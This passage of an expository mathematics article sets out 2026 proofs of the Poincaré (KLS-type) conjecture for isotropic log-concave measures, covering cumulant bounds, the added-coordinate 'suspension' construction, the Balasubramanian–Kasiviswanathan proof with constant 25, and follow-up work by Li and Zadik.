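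The proof must also bound the factor containing u through its integral over time. The induction hypothesis bounds I_(a+1) by 2b_a, but E_(a+1) at a single moment may be as large as b_(a+1), which is greater by a factor of Ka². Using b_(a+1) to bound the integral as well would multiply each summand by about a√K. The cross term would then be of order m·b_m regardless of K, and the induction would fail.

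This argument uses log-concavity in only two ways. Multiplying by the Gaussian factors and rescaling both preserve it, so the induction hypothesis applies to ν_t at every time. It also gives the third-moment bound 8.

With C = 16 one can take K = 144, and the theorem becomes

|κ_m(u)| ≤ 12^(m−1) (m−1)!.

For the linear function f(x) = u·x, T_d f = κ_(d+1)(u)/d!. Dividing by d! cancels the factorial in the cumulant bound, so |T_d f| ≤ 12^d in every degree and dimension.

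## From cumulants to all functions: the added coordinate

The cumulant theorem bounds T_d f when f is linear, but Song and Zhang's criterion requires a bound for every square-integrable f. When f is not linear, f(X) is not a coordinate of X, so the theorem does not cover the mixed cumulants of f(X) with the coordinates.

Bizeul and colleagues close this gap by constructing a log-concave vector in a much higher dimension, with one coordinate standing in for f(X). They call this construction suspension and say that they, not ChatGPT, came up with the idea.

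### Why one copy of X is not enough

The obvious candidate, the vector (f(X), X) in dimension n + 1, is log-concave only if f is affine. All its mass lies on the graph of f, and a log-concave measure has convex support, so the graph would have to contain the segments between its points.

Adding noise to f(X) spreads the mass around the graph. Let η be independent of X with the two-sided exponential density (β/2)e^(−β|s|), whose variance is 2/β². The density of (f(X) + η, X) at the point (s, x) is proportional to e^(−W), where

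W(s, x) = V(x) + β|s − f(x)|.

This W is the larger of the two functions V(x) + β(s − f(x)) and V(x) − β(s − f(x)). The maximum of two convex functions is convex, and the terms in s are linear, so it is enough that V − βf and V + βf are both convex. As in the criterion's proof, μ is one of the smooth approximating measures, with ∇²V ≥ a·Id for some a > 0. If the eigenvalues of ∇²f never exceed M in absolute value, both functions are convex as soon as

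βM ≤ a.

However, a may be tiny. Then β must be tiny too, and the noise, which has variance at least 2M²/a², dominates f(X).

### Many copies and little noise

The remedy is to replace f(X) with a normalized sum over many independent copies of X. Suppose that f has mean 0 and norm 1, that it is uncorrelated with every coordinate of X, and that M bounds its second derivatives as before. Take independent copies X_1, …, X_N of X and set

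S = (1/σ)·(N^(−1/2) Σ f(X_i) + η), where σ² = 1 + 2/β².

The vector (S, X_1, …, X_N) has Nn + 1 coordinates. Its density is proportional to e^(−W) with

W = Σ V(x_i) + β|σs − N^(−1/2) Σ f(x_i)|.

Again W is the larger of two functions. Up to a linear term in s, each of them is a sum over i of V(x_i) plus or minus (β/√N)f(x_i). Since every copy has its own variables, convexity can be checked one copy at a time, and it holds if βM/√N ≤ a, that is, if

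N ≥ (βM/a)².

So one can fix β arbitrarily large, making the noise arbitrarily small, and then choose N. Dividing by √N keeps the variance of the sum at 1 but reduces its second derivatives by a factor of √N. The sum therefore has little curvature, which the strong convexity of V absorbs.

With Gaussian noise of variance ε², the exponent would contain (σs − N^(−1/2) Σ f(x_i))²/(2ε²). Differentiating this twice multiplies the second derivatives of f by the distance from the graph, which is unbounded. Since ∇²V is bounded for the approximating measures, no N would make W convex everywhere unless f were affine. The absolute value avoids this because its slope is at most β at any distance from the graph.

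Isotropy is a short calculation. The N terms of the sum are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, so the normalized sum has variance 1, the noise adds 2/β², and division by σ brings the variance of S back to 1. The copies X_i are isotropic and independent of each other. The covariance of S with X_i is

E[f(X_i)X_i]/(σ√N) = 0,

because f is uncorrelated with the coordinates. This is the only reason for that assumption, and it is why linear functions need separate treatment.

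### Finding the Taylor tensors among the cumulants

Let w be the variable that goes with S in the Laplace transform, and z_1, …, z_N the vectors that go with the copies of X. The noise and the copies are independent, so the logarithm of the Laplace transform is a sum:

Λ(w, z_1, …, z_N) = log E e^(wη/σ) + Σ log E exp(w f(X)/(σ√N) + z_i·X).

All these expectations are finite near the origin. The function f grows at most quadratically, because its second derivatives are bounded, and strong convexity of V gives μ Gaussian tails.

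Now differentiate once in w and set w = 0. The noise term contributes its mean, which is zero. Each of the others gives the mean of f under the tilt by z_i, divided by σ√N. Therefore

∂Λ/∂w (0, z_1, …, z_N) = (1/(σ√N)) Σ F_f(z_i),

where F_f is the tilt average of f. Further derivatives in the z variables at zero are the mixed cumulants of S with coordinates of the copies. If the d coordinates come from two or more different copies, the derivative vanishes, since each term of the sum depends on a single z_i. If they all come from the same copy, the derivative is the corresponding entry of

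d!·T_d f/(σ√N).

The cumulant tensor with one index fixed at S thus contains N blocks, one for each copy. The squared norm of each block is (d!)²|T_d f|²/(σ²N), and together they contribute

(d!)²|T_d f|²/σ².

N has cancelled. The remaining entries, in which S appears more than once, can only increase the norm.

To illustrate the sizes involved, let f(x) = (x² − 1)/√2 under the standard Gaussian on the line. Then M = √2, a = 1 and T_2 f = 1/√2. Convexity requires N ≥ 2β². The table gives the mixed third cumulants of S with two equal coordinates, for the smallest such N.

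| β | N | Dimension | σ² | Each cumulant | Sum of their squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0.577 | 0.667 |
| 10 | 200 | 201 | 1.02 | 0.099 | 1.961 |
| 100 | 20,000 | 20,001 | 1.0002 | 0.010 | 1.9996 |

The individual cumulants tend to zero, while the sum of their squares approaches (2!)²|T_2 f|² = 2. For d ≥ 2, a theorem that bounded cumulants only along single directions would not help here, because the largest value of the N blocks on unit vectors is that of one block, which shrinks like 1/√N. The Hilbert–Schmidt norm works because it sums squares over all N blocks. Fixing one index at S is just as important, because the full cumulant tensor also contains N copies of the cumulants of X, so its norm generally grows with N.

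### The bound for every f

The vector (S, X_1, …, X_N) is isotropic and log-concave, so the cumulant theorem applies to it. With m = d + 1 and u the unit vector along the S axis, it gives

(d!)²|T_d f|²/σ² ≤ K^d (d!)².

The factorials cancel, leaving |T_d f|² ≤ σ²K^d. Since β is arbitrary, we can take σ² as close to 1 as we like, so |T_d f|² ≤ K^d.

So far we have assumed that f has bounded second derivatives. Such functions are dense among all square-integrable functions with mean zero that are uncorrelated with the coordinates. For fixed μ and d, T_d f depends continuously on f, because it is the integral of f against a tensor of polynomials. The bound therefore holds for every function of norm 1 in this larger class.

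A general f is a sum c + ℓ + h, where c is constant, ℓ is linear, and h has mean zero and is uncorrelated with the coordinates. The three parts are orthogonal. The constant has no Taylor coefficients of positive degree, the cumulant theorem bounds T_d ℓ directly, and suspension bounds T_d h. Consequently,

|T_d f| ≤ K^(d/2)(‖ℓ‖ + ‖h‖) ≤ √2·K^(d/2)‖f‖,

or, after squaring,

|T_d f|² ≤ 2K^d ‖f‖².

For d = 1, isotropy alone gives |T_1 f| ≤ ‖f‖. The criterion's hypothesis therefore holds in every degree with R = √(2K).

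The case d = 2 provides a check against earlier results. Letwin's inequality for quadratic forms, Var(X·MX) ≤ 8Tr(M²), implies τ_n² ≤ 8. Suspension leads back from third moments to quadratic forms. If τ_n² ≤ 8 in every dimension, then |T_2 f|² ≤ 2·8/(2!)² = 4 for functions of norm 1, which is equivalent to

Var(X·MX) ≤ 16 Tr(M²).

The constant is twice Letwin's, and the factor of 2 comes entirely from adding the linear part. For measures symmetric about the origin, quadratic functions are uncorrelated with linear ones, and the argument gives exactly 8.

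Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan need no extra coordinate, because their induction bounds the tensors of all functions f from the start.

### Why the cumulant bound must hold in every dimension

The argument bounds T_d f for a measure in dimension n by using cumulants in dimension Nn + 1, where N has no upper limit in terms of n. For example, if n = 100, a = 0.001, M = 10 and β = 10, N has to be at least 10^10, so the vector has about 10^12 coordinates.

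Suppose that the cumulant theorem held only with a constant K(D) that grew with the dimension D. Suspension would then give |T_d f|² ≤ σ²K(Nn + 1)^d, with N at least (βM/a)², so any growth in D, however slow, would make the bound depend on a and M. The constant a has to tend to zero as the smooth measures approach a general μ. For d ≥ 3, M also has to keep growing as f approaches the function with the largest |T_d f|, because that function is a polynomial of degree d and its second derivatives are unbounded.

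Meeting this requirement depends on the third moments, because the induction in the cumulant theorem gives a K roughly proportional to the bound on τ_n². The best such bound in 2023 was of order log n, so the same induction would have given a K that grew with the dimension. The bound of July 2026 is dimension-free, which makes K universal.

The bound must also hold for all isotropic log-concave measures. If μ is a product measure, so is the joint law of the copies of X, but the joint law generally stops being a product measure when S is included, because S depends on all the copies. A cumulant theorem for product measures alone would therefore not apply once S is added.

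### The complete chain

All the links are now in place. In the following list, C is the universal constant in the criterion.

1. Every isotropic log-concave measure in every dimension satisfies τ_n² ≤ 8. This is earlier work: Letwin and Bizeul extended Chen and Klartag's moment-measure method to all quadratic forms in July 2026.
2. For every unit vector u and every m ≥ 2, |κ_m(u)|² ≤ K^(m−1)((m−1)!)². Bizeul and colleagues prove this by induction on m, using Eldan's original localization process and link 1.
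3. For every d ≥ 1 and every square-integrable f, |T_d f| ≤ R^d‖f‖ with R = √(2K), if μ is isotropic and one of the smooth approximating measures. This also comes from Bizeul and colleagues, who apply link 2 to the vector with the added coordinate.
4. These Taylor bounds imply C_P(μ) ≤ CR² = 2CK. The criterion is due to Song and Zhang, and Bizeul and colleagues wrote out a proof of it along the same lines.
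5. The bound C_P(μ) ≤ 2CK holds for every isotropic log-concave μ. This is a standard approximation argument, which works because neither C nor K depends on a.
6. The Cheeger constant satisfies h(μ) ≥ 1/(3√(2CK)), so ψ_n ≤ 3√(2CK) in every dimension. This is earlier work by Buser and Ledoux, who proved ψ² ≤ 9C_P for log-concave measures.

Links 4 to 6 concern one measure at a time, in its own dimension. Only link 3 changes the dimension, and it does so before the Poincaré constant enters the argument. The first three links assume no bound on C_P, so the proof does not have to improve a weak bound over repeated rounds, and no loss accumulates.

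Bizeul and colleagues do not put a number on 2CK. With K = 144 and the rough estimate C ≈ 10⁹ for the criterion, the product is about 3·10¹¹. Most of this comes from link 4. Li and Zadik's explicit version of the criterion, which has a free parameter s, loses far less. Inserting |T_1 f|² ≤ 1 and |T_d f|² ≤ 2K^d for d ≥ 2, and summing the geometric series for s > K, one obtains

C_P ≤ s + 1 + 2K²/(s − K).

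The right side is smallest at s = (1 + √2)K, where it equals (1 + 2√2)K + 1, or about 552 for K = 144. Using De Ponti and Mondino's constant π instead of 9 then gives a Cheeger constant of at least about 0.024 for every isotropic log-concave measure.

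## Later in October 2026: a proof without random processes and an explicit constant

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan proved the conjecture with an explicit constant:

C_P(μ) ≤ 25 for every isotropic log-concave μ in every dimension.

Combining this bound with Buser and Ledoux's inequality ψ² ≤ 9C_P gives ψ² ≤ 225, so every isotropic log-concave measure has Cheeger constant h ≥ 1/15. Replacing the 9 with De Ponti and Mondino's π raises this lower bound to about 0.11. The best constant in the Poincaré form lies between 4, the value for the centred exponential, and 25, which the two authors say they have not fully optimized. They developed the proof in many exchanges with several AI models, but they themselves proposed its central device, a joint maximization over measures and functions.

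The proof bounds each coefficient c_d, the largest value of |T_d f| over functions f of norm 1. These bounds then give a bound on C_P. The proof uses neither a random process nor an added coordinate.

### Integrating gradients

Let f have mean zero. Write its gradient as b + v, where b is the constant vector ∫∇f dμ and v has mean zero. The linear function b·x has gradient b, and its norm is |b| because μ is isotropic. The rest of f, f − b·x, has gradient v. Suppose that integrating a mean-zero gradient never increases its norm by more than a factor j. Then

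‖f‖ ≤ |b| + j‖v‖ ≤ √(1 + j²)·‖∇f‖,

where the last step uses |b|² + ‖v‖² = ‖∇f‖². Hence C_P ≤ 1 + j².

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan bound j by integrating repeatedly, which requires tensor fields (tensor-valued functions). They call a symmetric tensor field compatible if its gradient is also symmetric in all indices. A compatible vector field is the gradient of a function, and a compatible matrix field is a Hessian. Every compatible field of order r + 1 is the gradient of a compatible field of order r, called its primitive, which is unique up to a constant tensor. Let J be the operator that takes a mean-zero compatible field of any order to its mean-zero primitive, and let ‖J‖ be the largest factor by which J multiplies the norm of a field.

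Applying the Poincaré inequality to each component shows that ‖J‖² ≤ C_P. Therefore

‖J‖² ≤ C_P ≤ 1 + ‖J‖²,

so including fields of every order costs at most 1. As in the criterion's proof, μ is first a smooth measure with ∇²V ≥ a·Id for some a > 0. This gives ‖J‖² ≤ 1/a, so ‖J‖ is finite. The goal is to show that ‖J‖² ≤ 24, whatever the value of a.

Constant fields need an operator of their own, since J acts only on fields with mean zero. Let Γ take a constant tensor to its mean-zero primitive, which is linear in x. By isotropy, Γ preserves the norm. On the line, applying Γ once and then J repeatedly gives

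1 → x → (x² − 1)/2 → (x³ − 3x − m₃)/6 → …,

where m₃ is the third moment. These are the Appell polynomials p_d, because each has mean zero and the previous one as its derivative. In n dimensions, J^(d−1)Γ takes a symmetric tensor T of order d to the polynomial p_T, and so

‖J^(d−1)Γ‖ = c_d.

The bounds on these coefficients are

c_1 = 1, c_2² ≤ 2, and c_d² ≤ (121/4)·(22.3)^(d−3) for d ≥ 3.

The bound for d = 2 is Letwin's inequality for quadratic forms, and the centred exponential attains it. But these bounds control J only on polynomials that arise from constants, so bounding J on all fields requires another estimate.

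### Comparing J with its adjoint

The adjoint J* goes in the opposite direction. For a function f with mean zero, J*f is the centred gradient of (−L)^(−1)f, and Γ*f is the mean that centring removes. Apart from rescaling and the order of the steps, this is the operation that Song and Zhang iterate. The estimate needed is

‖Jv‖² ≤ ‖J*v‖² + ‖Γ*v‖²

for every mean-zero compatible field v of order at least 1.

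On the line, this follows from the Bochner identity in a few steps. Let w = Jv, so that w′ = v, and let ψ = (−L)^(−1)w. Let z be the derivative of (−L)^(−1)v. Integrating by parts twice gives

‖w‖² = ∫ vψ′ dμ = ∫ zψ″ dμ ≤ ‖z‖·‖ψ″‖.

The Bochner identity gives ‖ψ″‖ ≤ ‖Lψ‖ = ‖w‖, so ‖w‖ ≤ ‖z‖. The estimate follows by splitting z into its centred part J*v and its mean Γ*v.

Keeping the curvature term in the Bochner identity improves the result. If v has norm 1 and s = ‖J*v‖² + ‖Γ*v‖², then

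‖Jv‖² ≤ s/(1 + as).

For the standard Gaussian on the line, where a = 1, this is an equality for every normalized Hermite polynomial. The polynomial of degree k has s = 1/k and ‖Jv‖² = 1/(k + 1).

In higher dimensions, the gradient and L do not commute. Applying −L to each component of a compatible field ∇^mψ with m ≥ 1 generally gives a field Y that is not compatible. The adjoint of integration uses only the compatible part of Y, and discarding the rest reduces the squared norm. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan show that the curvature term in the Bochner identity compensates for this loss.

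For example, when m = 1, let F = ∇²ψ, and at a given point choose coordinates in which ∇²V is diagonal with entries λ_i. For k ≠ l, the entry F_kl contributes (λ_k + λ_l)F_kl² to the curvature term. In the curl of Y, which measures how far Y is from being a gradient, all derivatives of F cancel, leaving the entries (λ_k − λ_l)F_kl.

A weighted Helmholtz–Hodge decomposition splits Y into a gradient and an orthogonal part with the same curl. Because V is convex, the contribution of F_kl to the squared norm of the orthogonal part is at most (λ_k − λ_l)²F_kl²/(λ_k + λ_l). What remains of the curvature term is at least

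(λ_k + λ_l)F_kl² − (λ_k − λ_l)²F_kl²/(λ_k + λ_l) = 4λ_kλ_l F_kl²/(λ_k + λ_l).

The projection replaces twice the arithmetic mean of λ_k and λ_l with twice their harmonic mean. Both means are at least a, so the Bochner estimate still holds with the same a. The proof for larger m completes a similar square at each point, and the constant does not depend on m.

### The growth argument

Suppose that ‖J‖² > 24. Then some f of norm 1 satisfies ‖J*f‖² > 24. Apply J* repeatedly and set

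u_m = ‖(J*)^m f‖², r_m = u_m/u_(m−1), and w_m = ‖Γ*(J*)^m f‖².

If f is an ordinary function, w_m = |T_(m+1) f|². In general w_m ≤ c_(m+1)², because J^mΓ and its adjoint have the same norm.

By the definition of the adjoint, u_m is the inner product of (J*)^(m−1)f with J(J*)^m f. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the comparison between J and J* then give

r_(m+1) ≥ r_m + a·r_m² − w_m/u_m.

The ratios can therefore fall only when part of the field becomes constant. For example, let f be the normalized Hermite polynomial of degree 4 under the standard Gaussian on the line. The ratios are 1/4, 1/3, 1/2 and then 0. They rise until (J*)³f is linear. The next gradient is constant, so centring it gives 0.

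But if the ratios start above 24, the field grows too fast for such losses to matter. The coefficient bounds limit the growth of w_m to a factor of 22.3 per step from m = 2 on, while u_m grows by the factor r_m. Since w_1 ≤ 2 and u_1 > 24, the second ratio is at least 24 − 2/24, or about 23.92. The next loss is at most 30.25/574, or about 0.05. The losses then keep shrinking, and Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan show that they never bring the ratio below 22.6.

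So w_m/u_m tends to zero. Eventually the curvature term a·r_m² exceeds the loss by a fixed amount at every step, and the ratios grow without bound. But no ratio can exceed ‖J‖², which is finite. This contradiction proves ‖J‖² ≤ 24 and hence C_P ≤ 25. With a smaller a, the contradiction only takes more steps to reach, so the bound survives in the limit as a tends to zero and holds for every isotropic log-concave measure.

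### A maximum in place of a random process

The coefficient bounds are proved by induction on the degree. For an isotropic μ and a function f of norm 1, let E_d = (d!)²|T_d f|². Suppose that E_d ≤ h_d for every degree d ≤ k. The goal is then to bound E_(k+1).

Bizeul and colleagues link consecutive orders through stochastic localization. The drift of one energy contains the next energy, and they integrate over all times. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan need the drift only at time 0. They multiply μ by e^(θ·x − s|x|²/2) and normalize, with θ a vector and s ≥ 0. All these measures are log-concave, and stochastic localization moves among them. At θ = 0 and s = 0, the drift of a quantity Q is

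∂Q/∂s + ½ Σ_i ∂²Q/∂θ_i².

If μ maximizes Q, neither term is positive, so the drift is at most zero. The measures with other values of θ and s are generally not isotropic, so the proof rescales by the inverse covariance, as Eldan's process does. This makes the energies independent of the choice of coordinates.

Maximizing E_k would bound E_(k+1) only where E_k is largest. The two authors instead maximize the quotient

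E_(k+1) / g(E_k/h_k)

over all isotropic log-concave measures in dimension n and all functions of norm 1. Here g is a decreasing, concave function with g(0) = 1 that stays above 1/2. The maximum exists because isotropic log-concave measures in a fixed dimension form a compact set, and because polynomials of degree at most k + 1 suffice as test functions.

At the maximum, let x = E_(k+1), u = E_k/h_k and q = −g′(u)/g(u). The drift condition for the quotient implies

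(drift of E_(k+1)) + (qx/h_k)·(drift of E_k) ≤ 0.

The drift of E_k contains a positive multiple of x, so the second term contributes a positive multiple of x². The negative terms grow at most in proportion to x, so x cannot be too large.

The drift of E_(k+1) contains a term with the cumulant κ_(k+2), which the induction hypothesis does not cover. To handle this term, the proof also maximizes over f. At a maximizing f, adding a small multiple of the linear function (T_1 f)·x to f does not change the quotient to first order. This condition controls the κ_(k+2) term together with a similar term from the drift of E_k, so neither needs its own bound.

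For the step from degree 2 to degree 3, the result is

q(7x/104 − 36u) ≤ 17 + 48/√x.

If g is the inverse of a suitable quadratic polynomial, this inequality fails whenever x > 1089·g(u). Since g is at most 1, a pair with E_3 > 1089 would have x > 1089·g(u) at the maximum. So E_3 ≤ 1089, and c_3² ≤ 1089/36 = 121/4. A different g, built from a cubic polynomial, works for all later steps, and each increase in degree multiplies the bound on c_d² by 22.3.

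The constants are this small partly because of a new estimate for third moments. Let S_i be the matrix E[X_i X⊗X]. The bound τ_n² ≤ 8 says that ΣS_i² is at most 8 times the identity. The new estimate is

Σ_i Tr(MS_iMS_i) ≤ 4 Tr(M²) for every symmetric matrix M.

The proof of the inequality uses the matrix field G from Chen and Klartag's moment-measure proof. The average of G is the identity, the average of X_i(G − Id) is S_i/2, and the coordinates X_i are orthonormal. If M has no negative eigenvalues, Bessel's inequality therefore bounds a quarter of the left side by E[Tr(MGMG)] − Tr(M²), and Letwin's estimate bounds E[Tr(MGMG)] by 2Tr(M²). For other M, replacing M by |M| can only increase the left side. Equality holds for the centred exponential on the line, where S = 2.

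With this estimate, and with half of the next energy retained, the coefficient of −E_k in the drift grows like 6k², compared with 16k² in the stochastic proof. For fourth cumulants, the maximization gives |κ_4(u)| ≤ 33 for every unit vector u, whereas the stochastic proof gave a bound of 405.

### What the October proofs have in common

The table compares the two proofs of the general conjecture that other authors gave after the first version of Song and Zhang's paper.

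| | Bizeul and colleagues | Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan |
|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | τ_n² ≤ 8 | Letwin's quadratic inequality and the bound for two matrix factors M |
| All degrees | Induction along Eldan's process | Induction at a maximum |
| All functions | Added coordinate | Included in the induction |
| Step to C_P | Song and Zhang's criterion | Growth argument for J |
| Constant | Not computed | 25 |

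Song and Zhang's second version also does not specify its constants. All three proofs depend on the higher-order cumulant bounds that Klartag and Lehec highlight in their note on slicing. Any other proof would also imply such bounds, since the Poincaré inequality gives c_d² ≤ C_P^d. Such a proof would also imply a dimension-free bound on τ_n.

Other parts of the argument can be replaced. The maximization can replace the random process, and it covers all functions without an added coordinate. With compatible fields, the proof of Song and Zhang's criterion no longer has to recover a tensor from its symmetric part or double the degree.

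Both routes to C_P iterate the same basic operation and control it with the Bochner identity. Both require the curvature a to be positive, but the final bound does not depend on its size.

### Work since October

Li and Zadik simplified the growth argument in November 2026. They start from an ordinary function f of norm 1 instead of a field of arbitrary order, and show that the mean gradient at step d is exactly T_d f. This gives their explicit version of the criterion, with its free parameter s, without using the operator norm ‖J‖. They note that none of the three October papers states this implication explicitly.

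Their inequality also shows which estimates determine the constant. With the coefficient bounds from the maximization, it gives

C_P ≤ s + 1 + 2/s + 30.25/(s(s − 22.3)) for s > 22.3.

The minimum is about 25.7, near s = 23.5, which is close to 25. The same inequality gave 552 with the cumulant bounds from the stochastic proof, so nearly all of the improvement comes from better bounds on c_d. If the centred exponential had the largest c_d in every degree, the inequality would give about 7.2. Getting a much smaller constant this way would therefore require a growth rate well below 22.3.

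Li and Zadik also quantify the link between the Poincaré inequality and estimation. A log-concave measure has Poincaré constant at most C if and only if, for every t > 0 and every function f, the best estimate of f(X) from √t·X plus standard Gaussian noise leaves at least a fraction 1/(1 + Ct) of the variance of f(X) unexplained. With C = 25 and t = 1/25, at least half of the variance remains unexplained for every f in every dimension.

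A November survey, *Geometric Functional Inequalities for Markov Processes* (2026), describes the conjecture in terms of random motion towards equilibrium. For a log-concave measure, the only structural obstacle to fast convergence is the time needed to cross the measure in its widest directions. The survey cites 1/25 as a possible constant, with which the lowest non-zero eigenvalue of −L is at least 1/(25‖Cov(μ)‖).

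Bizeul had proposed a similar conjecture for the log-Sobolev inequality, which bounds entropy instead of variance. It concerns log-concave measures whose linear functions have Gaussian-type tails, meaning that E e^(u·(X − EX)) ≤ e^(σ²|u|²/2) for every vector u. The conjecture is that their log-Sobolev constant is at most a universal multiple of σ². Li and Zadik proved a bound of order σ²n^(1/4). OpenAI announced a proof of the dimension-free bound, which Li and Zadik report was part of its release of 722 papers on 6 October.
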